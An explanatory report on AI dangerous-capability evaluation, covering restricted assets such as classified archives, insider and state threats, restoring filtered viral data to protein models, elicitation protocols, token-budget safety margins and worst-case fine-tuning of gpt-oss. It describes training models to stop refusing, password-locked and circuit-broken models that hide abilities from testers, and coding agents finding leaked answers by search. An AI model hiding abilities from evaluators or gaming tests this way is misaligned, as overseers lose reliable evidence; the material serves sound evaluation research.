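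A version of a model that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests is not a restricted asset in the sense used here, because the developer had it all along. If the developer's own testers examined that version, a customer who receives it has nothing the testers lacked. If they examined only the version that refuses, their setup was weaker than the customer's and the inability argument fails, but a better test would fix this.

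The government may have versions of AI models that rarely refuse requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) covers a contract document, released after a lawsuit, that describes "OpenAI Mission Models" made for national security uses, with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say that the document was a draft and that the final agreement has no such wording. A government lawyer had first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but later withdrew the confirmation. A later amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out the text.

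**Unpublished know-how.** *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, examines the secret techniques that make AI systems better, including scaffolds, prompting methods and training methods. A secret method resembles a restricted asset because only a few people have it. But another team with similar skill may invent it independently, and according to the study, some methods keep their value for only weeks. It is better to treat the improvement as a systems gain that has not spread yet, since testers can look for the method themselves. The exception is a method that someone could develop only with a restricted asset, for example by tuning a scaffold for months on a secret cyber range.

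Something can also become or stop being a restricted asset without anyone moving it. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes contracts under which four AI companies may receive defence benchmark datasets and briefings on military missions and threats. A February 2026 amendment also lets OpenAI place its engineers with military commands. Some of the company's staff may therefore have seen material that its testers have not. If those staff cannot share it, the testers have no more to work with than before, so the definition of a restricted asset should refer to what the testers could use, not to what anyone at the company knows.

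### Who might cause harm

The *lawful holder* is an agency or company that combines a model with its own asset for a legitimate purpose. For example, an agency that wants better intelligence summaries may end up with a system that can also plan attacks at a level nobody assessed. Harm could come from an accident, from officials who trust the system too much, or from a later decision to use the new ability. Because the holder need not have hostile intent at the start, this case is easy to leave out of a threat model about criminals and terrorists.

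The *insider* is someone who has permission to use the system but uses it for another purpose. Agencies divide secrets into compartments to limit the damage one person can do. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs an AI infrastructure company, says that this protection fails if every analyst's AI assistant holds all of the agency's secrets. An Iraq analyst could then ask for the names of agents in Asia. An insider with such a system can draw on many compartments at once and use the system to connect what they contain.

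A *state programme* sets out to build a dangerous capability and has the money, staff and time to do it. It can start from an open-weight model and alter it without the developer's knowledge. Its assets may include the results of earlier weapons work, and it can produce new ones by running experiments. A developer's test is least informative about this actor, because the developer can observe neither the programme's assets nor its methods. But a programme with strong assets may have been dangerous long before it had a good model, so estimating the added risk requires knowing how much of the work the model replaces or speeds up.

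Finally, a thief or a careless employee can make a restricted asset widely available. RAND's study helps explain how this can happen, although it covers AI companies' methods rather than classified archives. Its 20 experts thought attacks through people and weak internal procedures were highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states. An employee could reveal some company methods in a casual conversation because they are so compact. A large archive is harder to steal, but a model trained on it holds much of the archive's value in one file.

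Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it, though others can sell it on. A leaked software flaw may do harm for only a short time, because the software's maker can repair it once it is public, but nobody can repair a leaked set of biological measurements. If such a set spreads, premise 3 of the inability argument, that the testers' setup will remain at least as strong as the actor's, can fail for a great many people in the same week.

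### Why few holders also means little evidence

Goemans and colleagues write that an asset gain weakens model-level safety measures only against the limited number of actors who hold the asset. This would justify developers focusing on scaffolds and other improvements that anyone can copy only if the few holders are unlikely to cause harm and the asset will stay with them.

The first premise is reasonable for many agencies, which work under laws and have much to lose. It is much weaker for covert weapons programmes, which can do more damage than an ordinary criminal. The second premise depends on security that outsiders cannot inspect. Each asset may have only two or three holders, but there are many assets, so many organisations in total may be able to obtain some asset gain.

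Even when the argument holds, the size of the gain remains unknown. Thousands of programmers can try a public scaffold and report what they find, but an agency that tries a model on one archive may produce only a single result, which it has good reason to keep secret and nobody else can repeat. Trump and colleagues write that state-controlled and proprietary datasets create uncertainty about capabilities that outsiders cannot easily evaluate. Goemans and colleagues go further and say that it is difficult to establish even the current level of asset gains, let alone forecast it.

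The lack of evidence doesn't justify assuming either that classified data makes models dangerous or that it adds nothing. Much of an archive may repeat public material that a model was already trained on, but testing the model without the archive in effect treats the gain as zero.

### Reading secrets and learning from them

Commercial models usually read classified material through *retrieval-augmented generation*, which German describes. Software searches a protected library for passages relevant to a question and passes them to the model, which uses them to write its answer. The model's parameters do not change, and such systems often delete the questions and answers at the end of a session. An analyst can search only the libraries that match their clearance.

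Retrieval alone can produce an asset gain, because the model can use facts that no tester gave it. But the model uses only the passages that the search finds and that fit into its context window. Training on the whole collection changes the model's parameters, so it may pick up patterns that run across thousands of records. Training also weakens compartments, because access to the records can no longer be restricted separately from access to the model. German warns that the right prompt could draw out the contents of a confidential file that a model had trained on.

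The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that the training the Pentagon was considering in March 2026 would take place in secure environments and could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, company staff would need security clearance to see any of it, and officials planned to test the models on unclassified data first. The training would produce separate versions of the models for military use, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*.

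That first stage could show whether the method works at all, if the department compares a model before and after training on unclassified military material. The department could publish the result without revealing secrets, but it would still not learn how much the classified material adds. A defence official expected training on classified data to make models more accurate at certain tasks, according to The Daily Perspective's *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026), an AI-written summary of the same reporting. The official favours the plan and gave no measurement.

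Government versions of commercial models are further along. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon had approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work only, after months of security testing. A senior official told Vincent in September 2026 that about 90% of the work on classified networks had moved from Anthropic's models to those of other companies. He added that users of Maven, a military targeting and intelligence system, liked newer versions of ChatGPT better and found xAI's Grok much faster.

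These remarks are about the closest thing in the public record to a comparison of models on secret data, but they concern users' preferences and speed, and they come from an official whose department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic. None of the reports gives the same model's score with and without a classified asset, so they show that the conditions for gains from such assets exist, but not that any gain has occurred.

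### Putting withheld data back into biological models

Biology offers a more open comparison. A *biological sequence model* learns from the letters of DNA or proteins as a language model learns from text. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained on about 9 trillion letters from all domains of life. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, to make the model less useful for designing dangerous viruses. The model did badly on human viruses. Researchers could then put such data back and measure what changed.

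*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study involving some of the same researchers. In that study, further training on human viruses made Evo 2 better at predicting other human viruses, including ones it had not trained on. It also got better at predicting which variants of the virus that causes COVID-19 could escape immunity.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how far such an improvement spreads by further training Evo 2 on some viruses and testing it on held-back relatives. When the held-back species belonged to the same genus as the training data, the model soon predicted it about as well as the harmless sequences in its original training. When a whole genus was held back, the improvement was much weaker. In one virus family, the model's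 perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 20% but stayed above the level for harmless sequences. In the other family, it did not fall significantly.

Wei and colleagues also tested how well Evo 2 could rank mutations by their effect, using a correlation where 0 means no agreement with laboratory results and 1 means perfect agreement. Further training raised the average from 0.034 to 0.164, a large relative gain but still a weak correlation. The new score was close to that of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not removed viruses from its training data. But ESM-2 is a different kind of model, so the comparison doesn't show how well Evo 2 would have performed if its developers had left the viral data in.

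Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that missing comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. With researchers from the AI Security Institute, they trained protein models of the ESM-2 design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on all the data and others without some or all of the viral proteins. They then trained filtered models on the missing data and checked whether they caught up with the models trained on all of it. The table shows how much the correlation for ranking mutations rose from the smallest model to the largest.

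| Proteins tested | Gain with viral data in training | Gain without viral data in training |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Without viral data, the models gained only about 36% as much on viral proteins from growing larger as they did with it, though the 95% confidence interval is wide (13% to 60%). They lost almost nothing on other proteins. The data therefore helped larger models more. If the same holds for other assets, someone who measures how much an asset helps an old model will underestimate how much it helps a stronger one.

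Putting the data back restored nearly all of the lost ability. The computing power cost less than 80 dollars even for the largest model, so it was no real barrier to someone who had the data. The cost rose with the size of the model, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger ones.

The loss was also uneven. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about three quarters of the loss in predicting viral proteins, and they were the only family with a statistically clear loss in ranking mutations. Two other families showed almost no loss. Withholding only some viruses from a mid-sized model's training data left its performance on the others largely unchanged. The amount of data removed is therefore a poor predictor of how much performance a model loses.

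Language models show a similar pattern. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text about dangerous biology before training, and the resulting models withstood a larger amount of hostile fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter on its 6.9-billion-parameter model would still cost less than 100 dollars for someone who already has a suitable dataset. When that dataset is restricted, most actors cannot obtain it.

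The experiments support the claim that an asset can add an ability which size alone adds only slowly. They also show that near relatives of the missing data can replace part of it, so a dataset is restricted in practice only if its close substitutes are restricted too. Several things limit the comparison with classified archives:

- The withheld data was public, and Maiwald and colleagues did not count the cost of finding and preparing it.
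- It was the same kind of material as the rest of the training data. A classified archive may hold images, reports and sensor records that a model finds harder to use.
- Each protein model was trained only once, so some differences between sizes could be due to chance.
- The tests measured predictions about viruses. Maiwald and colleagues state that no benchmark yet converts such scores into a risk of harm.

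### Tiered access to biological data

If the data is the main barrier, one response is to control who gets it. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed five *Biosecurity Data Levels* for such controls. A dataset's level depends on what a model could be expected to learn from it.

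| Level | What a model could learn |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| 2 | Traits such as host range in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in virus families likely to infect humans |
| 4 | Changes that make viruses with pandemic potential more dangerous than known natural forms |

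Level 0 would have no restrictions, and each higher level would have stricter controls. These would include logs of who used the data, alarms for unusual downloads and limits on how much a user can take. Scientists using especially sensitive data would work in a *trusted research environment*, where they run their programs on the data and can take out only results that pass a check. If they train a model there on highly hazardous data, its parameters must stay inside.

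The proposal mainly covers new data that is not yet widely available. This avoids the hopeless task of recalling data that thousands of laboratories have already copied, but existing public sequences stay public. Bloomfield and colleagues also want governments to lift the restrictions on a pathogen during a significant outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives. A restricted dataset could then become widely available at short notice, and anyone whose earlier tests relied on the restriction would have to reconsider them.

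The levels are based on the assumption that data mainly teaches models abilities closely related to its content. The protein experiments partly support this, because withholding data on one group of viruses had little effect on predictions about others. But the proposal also assumes that laboratory measurements of what viruses do are more dangerous than sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if models can generalise well enough from such data. Maiwald and colleagues found a small sign of generalisation when further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins recovered part of the filtered model's ability on viral proteins.

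Tiered access would deliberately create restricted assets, which could lead to asset gains that most testers cannot measure. Unlike a secret archive, a controlled dataset has a known custodian and a record of its users. The custodian could let approved testers train a model on the dataset inside the protected environment and compare it with the original model to directly measure the asset gain for that model and dataset.

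## How testers estimate what a better-equipped user could achieve

Most testers hold no restricted assets, and some users will have more time or money than they do. To estimate what a better-equipped user could achieve, testers try hard to improve the model's results, measure how much their efforts helped, and allow for what they could not try. This allowance, called the *safety margin*, is the distance they keep between a test score and a capability threshold.

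### An elicitation protocol step by step

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published example guidelines in 2024 for estimating what a model could do after moderate further improvement, without testers having to make every improvement themselves.

Testers first divide their tasks into a development set, which they use to try out prompts, tools and training, and a test set, which they keep for the final score. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of governments, calls tuning on the tasks used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, the network suggests setting aside 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Its guidance is about automated question sets, but much of it also applies to agents.

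The next step is basic elicitation, for which METR recommends fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, then putting it in the best available scaffold. At a minimum, the scaffold should let the model reason step by step, run commands and see the output, and handle tasks that are too long for its working memory. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the testers use the one that performs best.

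The testers then read the records of failed runs and sort the failures by how easily someone could fix them.

| Type of failure | Example | What testers do in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure, after trying to fix it on the development tasks |
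| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development tasks and accept any failures that remain |

Sorting failures by cause can change the score a great deal. Suppose a model succeeds at 30 of 100 test tasks, and its 70 failures consist of 12 refusals, 5 crashes, 8 trade-offs and 45 real failures. Counting the refusals and crashes as successes raises the score to 47, and counting the trade-offs as well raises it to 55. This is deliberately generous, because a model that had not refused might have made a mistake later. Testers took a similar approach with GPT-4 before its release. They could not fine-tune the model, so they corrected by hand the mistakes they thought fine-tuning would remove, according to Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4*.

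Testers keep working on the development tasks until they have dealt with every major cause of failure, or have dealt with the top five and keep finding new ones. They run the test tasks only after that. An outside reviewer can read the failed runs to check that the testers sorted them honestly. METR also lists warning signs. If the score falls after testers exclude or rerun faulty attempts, they may be gaming the evaluation. If the model does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks, the improvements may work only on the development tasks.

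In their final report, the testers state that they know of no easy way to greatly improve the model's performance, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. Ideally, another team later tries to beat their score. METR called these recommendations informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these three types.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the British institute's teams use. Researchers choose a baseline, run a small pilot study, and report what worked and what failed, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. A team that has found the best setup for one model may therefore have to start again with the next.

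### How much METR's own effort added

To set a safety margin, testers need to know how much capability further work usually adds. METR measured this with agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It assembled 195 fairly easy tasks in 12 families, such as repairing a faulty server, building a simple web service and estimating quantities without internet access. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task.

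METR first kept a simple scaffold fixed and changed the version of GPT-4. The model succeeded on 5% of the tasks after pre-training alone, and the post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR then kept the post-trained version and improved the scaffold with better prompts and tools for browsing, editing files and reading images. In the most elaborate scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose the best one. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

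OpenAI's post-training improved agent performance about three times as much as METR's work on the scaffold did, and about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's most elaborate agent. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once the developer has trained the model well for agent tasks. But a poor scaffold could easily reduce performance, since two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

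The experiment may have overstated or understated the achievable gain. METR chose some tasks because an agent had already succeeded at similar ones, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents, and it spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. But it could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public service, left many obvious techniques untried and did not focus on dangerous tasks, for which OpenAI may have done less to optimise the models. The 8-point gain is a poor basis for a margin today because it comes from one team's work on a 2023 model.

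### Scores at larger budgets

METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, but current models often continue to improve far beyond that. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, measured models' *80% time horizons* on hacking tasks. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

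A low token limit distorts the result because a model runs out first on the longest and hardest tasks. AISI estimates that the simulated attack *The Last Ones* would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. In an earlier study of simulated attacks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that the operator needed no particular technical skill to get this gain.

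AISI says it sometimes uses a low token limit because, without its cap of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded so often on its short tasks that it could not calculate a time horizon. A capped score is useful for comparing models, but a developer that uses it to argue that a model is safe must add a much larger margin.

McFadyen and colleagues give a simple way to check whether a test stopped too early. They take the score *y* at the largest budget and at half that budget, and calculate how fast the score is still rising:

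g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

The result, g, is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a value below 1 counts as a plateau. Suppose a model scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million. Then g is 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10, so the testers have measured only a lower bound on what the model can do.

A plateau does not prove that a model has reached its limit either, because a different scaffold might make better use of the tokens. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit. They also found that newer models gain more from large token budgets, mainly because they solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. A margin based on an older model may therefore be too small for a newer one.

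### Models trained to hide an ability

Testers usually can't tell how much of a model's ability they have missed. Researchers can find out in an artificial case by hiding a known ability in a model and checking which techniques recover it. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) did this with language models that revealed an ability only when the prompt contained a password. The ability was harder to recover from models made with a new method based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing, than from ordinary password-locked models.

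On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. The results also suggested that combining techniques helps. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever possible, but outside testers who can only send prompts to a model can't fine-tune it.

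*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains why such experiments give only limited reassurance. The researchers designed the models to underperform, and a model that learned to do so on its own might respond differently to fine-tuning. Researchers also have to know about an ability before they can hide it, so they can't check whether their techniques would reveal one that nobody knows about.

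Restricted assets also differ from a password-locked ability, which the model already has and fine-tuning only has to make usable. A model that has never seen a secret archive lacks the facts in it, so no technique can recover them unless the model can work them out from other information.

### Training a model for the worst case

Testers can find out what an attacker could do with fine-tuning most directly by training a dangerous version of the model first. This matters most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw the weights after release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment of such a release should include the ways an attacker could feasibly modify the model.

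*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI estimated what a better-equipped user could achieve with the larger gpt-oss model. The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe prompts, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. They then used OpenAI's best internal methods to train separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

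In biology, OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web and gave it specialist datasets, including some that a novice could not have put together. They also had another model insert errors into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. The trained model improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On OpenAI's tests, it beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its *High* threshold, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

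Training the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges improved its results on harder ones only slightly. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as using time poorly or giving up too early, so more training in hacking did little to fix them. Wallace and colleagues also extrapolated from their results that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

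OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the trained versions did not reach the High threshold, and the company released the model. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. The review was narrow, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval for what it published.

The study's findings apply to an attacker like the one the researchers imagined, at the time of the test. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple scaffolds and fairly small training sets, which contained no real undisclosed software flaws. They did not give rival open-weight models the same training, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could already be. The hacking results are also out of date as a guide to AI in general. None of the models in OpenAI's study completed its simulated networks without hints, but McFadyen and colleagues report that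 a version of Claude Mythos Preview has since completed both of AISI's simulated networks.

Before the gpt-oss study, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions of its models trained for specific dangerous tasks, and that its public reports did not clearly show it was doing so. The gpt-oss study addresses part of this criticism, for one model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies rarely test a model both with and without its safety measures, which is simpler than training it for harm.

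A reader of Adler's post objected that the most capable version of a model does not exist at release, because people keep building better scaffolds afterwards. Adler largely agreed, but replied that companies sometimes have specialised versions in house and do not seem to test even those.

### From a model's limit to an actor's resources

No tester can try every scaffold, budget and training method. Goemans and colleagues propose asking only what an actor with given resources can elicit in a given time. Testers would then know they had done enough once they matched or exceeded that actor.

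AISI uses elicitation experiments in a similar way. Its protocol distinguishes actors by their elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A curve of scores at different budgets can represent several of these actors. As McFadyen and colleagues point out, the high end shows what a well-funded group could achieve and the low end what almost anyone could.

Redwood Research compares testers with the attackers they stand in for, using the example of 100 full-time contractors who try to misuse a model. The contractors probably outnumber lone terrorists, and each is probably more skilled. If someone later publishes a better scaffold, the contractors can use it too, so they keep their advantage.

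This argument assumes that attackers' improvements come mainly from public sources, which is plausible for lone terrorists but much less so for a state. It also assumes that the contractors keep testing after release, because tests finished before release cannot include scaffolds developed later. Goemans and colleagues add that even with a standard tied to resources, a developer may not be able to anticipate everything users might elicit.

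### Setting a safety margin

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a certain criminal group will not reach a hacking threshold within six months. The developer has set the threshold at an 80% time horizon of 40 hours. The group can afford 50 million tokens per task now, and the developer expects the price of tokens to halve over the six months. The first two rows of the table use AISI's rough estimates for the best models, and the other rows are assumptions for this example.

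| Step | Multiply by | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Test at 2.5 million tokens | – | 2 hours |
| Test at 50 million tokens | 7 | 14 hours |
| Allow for cheaper tokens, so 100 million per task | 1.57 | 22 hours |
| Allow for better scaffolds | 1.5 | 33 hours |
| Allow for errors in the test and the forecast | 1.3 | 43 hours |

The figure of 1.57 comes from AISI's two measurements, between which the budget grew 20-fold and the horizon grew 7-fold. If the horizon is proportional to a power of the budget, the exponent is log 7 / log 20, or about 0.65. Doubling the budget then multiplies the horizon by 2^0.65, or about 1.57.

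The projected horizon of 43 hours is above the threshold of 40, so the developer cannot make the claim for six months. If it tests at 50 million tokens, its margin is 1.57 × 1.5 × 1.3, or about 3.1, and the model would have to score below about 13 hours to pass. If it tested only at 2.5 million tokens, it would need a margin of about 21. The largest part of that margin accounts for the effect of the extra tokens, which the developer can measure directly by testing at the budget the group can afford.

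The developer could also make the claim for a shorter period. If prices and scaffolds improve at the same steady rates, over three months cheaper tokens multiply the horizon by about 1.25 and better scaffolds multiply it by about 1.22. With the same allowance for errors, the projected horizon is 28 hours. The developer can then defend the claim for three months, but has to test the model again before that period ends.

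The allowance for scaffolds is the least reliable number in the calculation. METR's experiment measured success rates on easy tasks, which testers can't convert into time horizons, and a single clever scaffold could suddenly produce a gain larger than the allowance. Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent, but the effects of scaffolds and budgets often depend on each other.

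The effect of a larger budget is easier to forecast, and AISI is working on ways to predict results at large budgets from runs with smaller ones. But Goemans and colleagues write that it is still difficult to rely heavily on forecasts in safety decisions. If they are right, a developer that needs a long-range forecast to justify a release should make a claim that covers a shorter period or strengthen its safeguards.

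### Stand-ins for secret data

The calculation leaves out restricted assets, and testers have no measurement of their effect to add. Ordinary protocols can also hide the problem. METR treats a failure caused by missing knowledge as spurious if a few generally useful facts, such as today's date, would fix it. If the model lacks a fact that only one task requires, METR classes the failure as real, and it can remain in the final score. Yet someone with the right secret file may find this kind of failure the easiest to fix.

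Testers can measure the effect of a stand-in that resembles the restricted asset but is available to them. For undisclosed software flaws, they could plant new flaws in copies of real programs and give the model a list of them. For an intelligence archive, they could use a company's private records or write a fictional archive. In both cases, they would run the same tasks with and without the material. The experiments that withheld viral data from biological models and then restored it made the same kind of comparison with public data.

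OpenAI's study of gpt-oss contains a small example of testing a model with information that a better-equipped user might have, although the study had a different purpose. The models completed none of the simulated networks without hints from the testers, and an insider or a spy might have the kind of information in those hints. The models sometimes used the hints poorly, so a test has to show both that an asset contains the answer and that the model can use it.

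The same study shows that a stand-in can mislead unless it is something the model really lacks. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training to about half their size, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without such a cut. The remaining half may have contained much of the same information, so this result doesn't show that biological data adds little. By contrast, the protein models that had seen no viral data at all lost a great deal of ability.

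To support an estimate for a real asset, a stand-in should also have a similar form, play the same role in the task and contain a similar amount of non-public information. Testers can often arrange the first two, but they cannot check the third without seeing the real asset. Even a well-designed stand-in may therefore produce an estimate that is too high or too low. For example, a fictional archive may be tidier and more useful than the real one, or it may lack a crucial record.

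A more cautious test is to give the model every fact that an expert thinks the task requires. If the model still fails, missing facts were not the only obstacle, and an archive of only those facts would probably not be enough in that setup. If it succeeds, the testers have found a way an asset could be dangerous, but they still do not know whether anyone has such an asset. This method works best for assets that supply knowledge and is little help in assessing a test range that gives a model feedback over thousands of attempts.

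### Cleared experts and national security bodies

Testers need someone to choose those facts, and the people best qualified often have a security clearance. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's staff of about 100 as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, some of them from British intelligence agencies. A cleared expert can tell whether a model's answer would help a real weapons programme, or whether a public test leaves out the hardest step. They may be able to share that judgement without revealing the secret information behind it.

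But an expert's knowledge is limited in ways outsiders can't see. One person may be cleared to see only part of the government's information, and probably knows much less about what a hostile state has. Experts can also judge a model's answers more easily than they can predict what it would find in a million records that no person has read.

A government could include restricted assets in its tests. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national security authorities to build such evaluations. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the tests would take place in classified environments. According to The Decoder, CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations,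 and developers give it versions of their models with weaker safeguards.

If officials testing a model in a classified environment only ask it secret questions, they learn what it can do without the restricted asset. Public accounts of these agreements do not establish that CAISI also gives models secret data and measures the resulting gain. Goemans and colleagues warn that results from such partnerships are hard to generalise because each restricted asset is so unusual.

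Testers cannot forecast the gain from most restricted assets, because they have no measurement to start from. They can still calculate how large the gain would have to be to change the decision. In the three-month example, the projected horizon was 28 hours and the threshold was 40. An asset that multiplied the horizon by more than about 1.4 would therefore push it past the threshold, if the asset's effect is independent of the other gains. Officials who hold an asset could test whether its effect is that large and tell the developer only yes or no.

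### When elicitation puts a limit on risk

Redwood Research treats a capability evaluation as an attempt to find an upper limit on harm. Testers choose a measure of harm, build a similar but safer task, get the model's best performance on it, and use the result to estimate the most harm that could occur. This estimate is an upper limit only if certain assumptions hold, and an unknown asset affects each assumption differently.

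| Assumption | If the actor uses public tools and data | If the actor holds an unknown asset |
|---|---|---|
| The test task includes what is hard about the real one | Experts can check this against known attacks | The asset may remove the hard part or make a different attack possible |
| Testers are at least as well equipped as the actor | Testers can compare skills, staff and budgets | False, or impossible to check, wherever the asset matters |
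| The model performs as well in the test as it would for the actor | Fine-tuning gives some assurance | Fine-tuning still helps, but the actor may be able to train the model better |
| Conditions stay the same until the next test | Testers can watch for new public methods | The actor can add an asset without anyone outside knowing |

The assumption about equipment fails most clearly, because extra staff and computing power may not make up for an asset the testers lack. Testers also cannot choose a safety margin to cover a gain when they don't know its size.

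The assumption about the model's performance still partly holds. Testers can still train a model to stop refusing, regardless of what assets other people have. But Redwood Research notes that training can fail to bring out an ability if the graders can neither recognise good work nor demonstrate it themselves. An actor with real weapons measurements or a realistic test range may be able to grade answers that outside testers cannot, and so train the model to do things that the testers' version never learned.

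Deployments can also change after testing. Redwood Research suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of short periods and testing again whenever conditions change. This is practical for scaffolds because the people who build them often publish them. But if an agency connects a released model to its archive, the developer may not find out, so it has to schedule the next test without knowing whether the last result still applies to that agency.

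## Testing a released model again

Testers can check whether an old result still holds by repeating the test with whatever has become available since. They keep the model and tasks the same, add one new thing, such as a newly published scaffold, and measure how the success rate changes. A higher score must come from the addition, from chance, or from another change that the testers overlooked, and much of the work in a re-test goes into ruling out the last two.

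### Keeping everything else the same

A developer can store a fixed copy of the parameters, called a *snapshot*, for every model it releases. Anyone can store a snapshot of an open-weight model and check later that the file is identical. Outside testers who use a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls, depend on the developer to keep offering the same version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that companies disclose little about how often they update their models.

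Testers also need to store the instructions, tools, token limit, number of attempts and grading method. When they re-test, they should run the old setup again as well as the new one. Suppose a model scored 20% in spring and scores 30% in autumn with a new scaffold. If it scores 28% in autumn with the old scaffold, the new scaffold explains only about 2 of the 10 points, and something else has changed since spring. Testers who compared the new result only with the spring score would attribute the whole rise to the new scaffold.

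A model's score may rise on a retest because the tasks have leaked. A snapshot cannot memorise tasks posted online after its training ended, but the system around it can still get the answers. It may find them with a search tool, as the coding agents in Liu and Han's early runs did, or the scaffold's builder may have tuned the scaffold on the same public tasks. An updated model may also have trained on those tasks. Testers can guard against this by keeping some tasks private. If the score rises on the public tasks but not on equally hard private ones, a leak is the most likely explanation.

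A new grader can also produce an apparent gain. Suppose the model solves 20% of the tasks in both spring and autumn. The spring grader misses a fifth of the correct solutions, so the score is 16%. The autumn grader accepts every correct solution and a tenth of the wrong ones, so the score is 20% plus 8%, or 28%. The model appears to have gained 12 points. Testers who saved the spring answers can remove this apparent gain by regrading them with the new grader.

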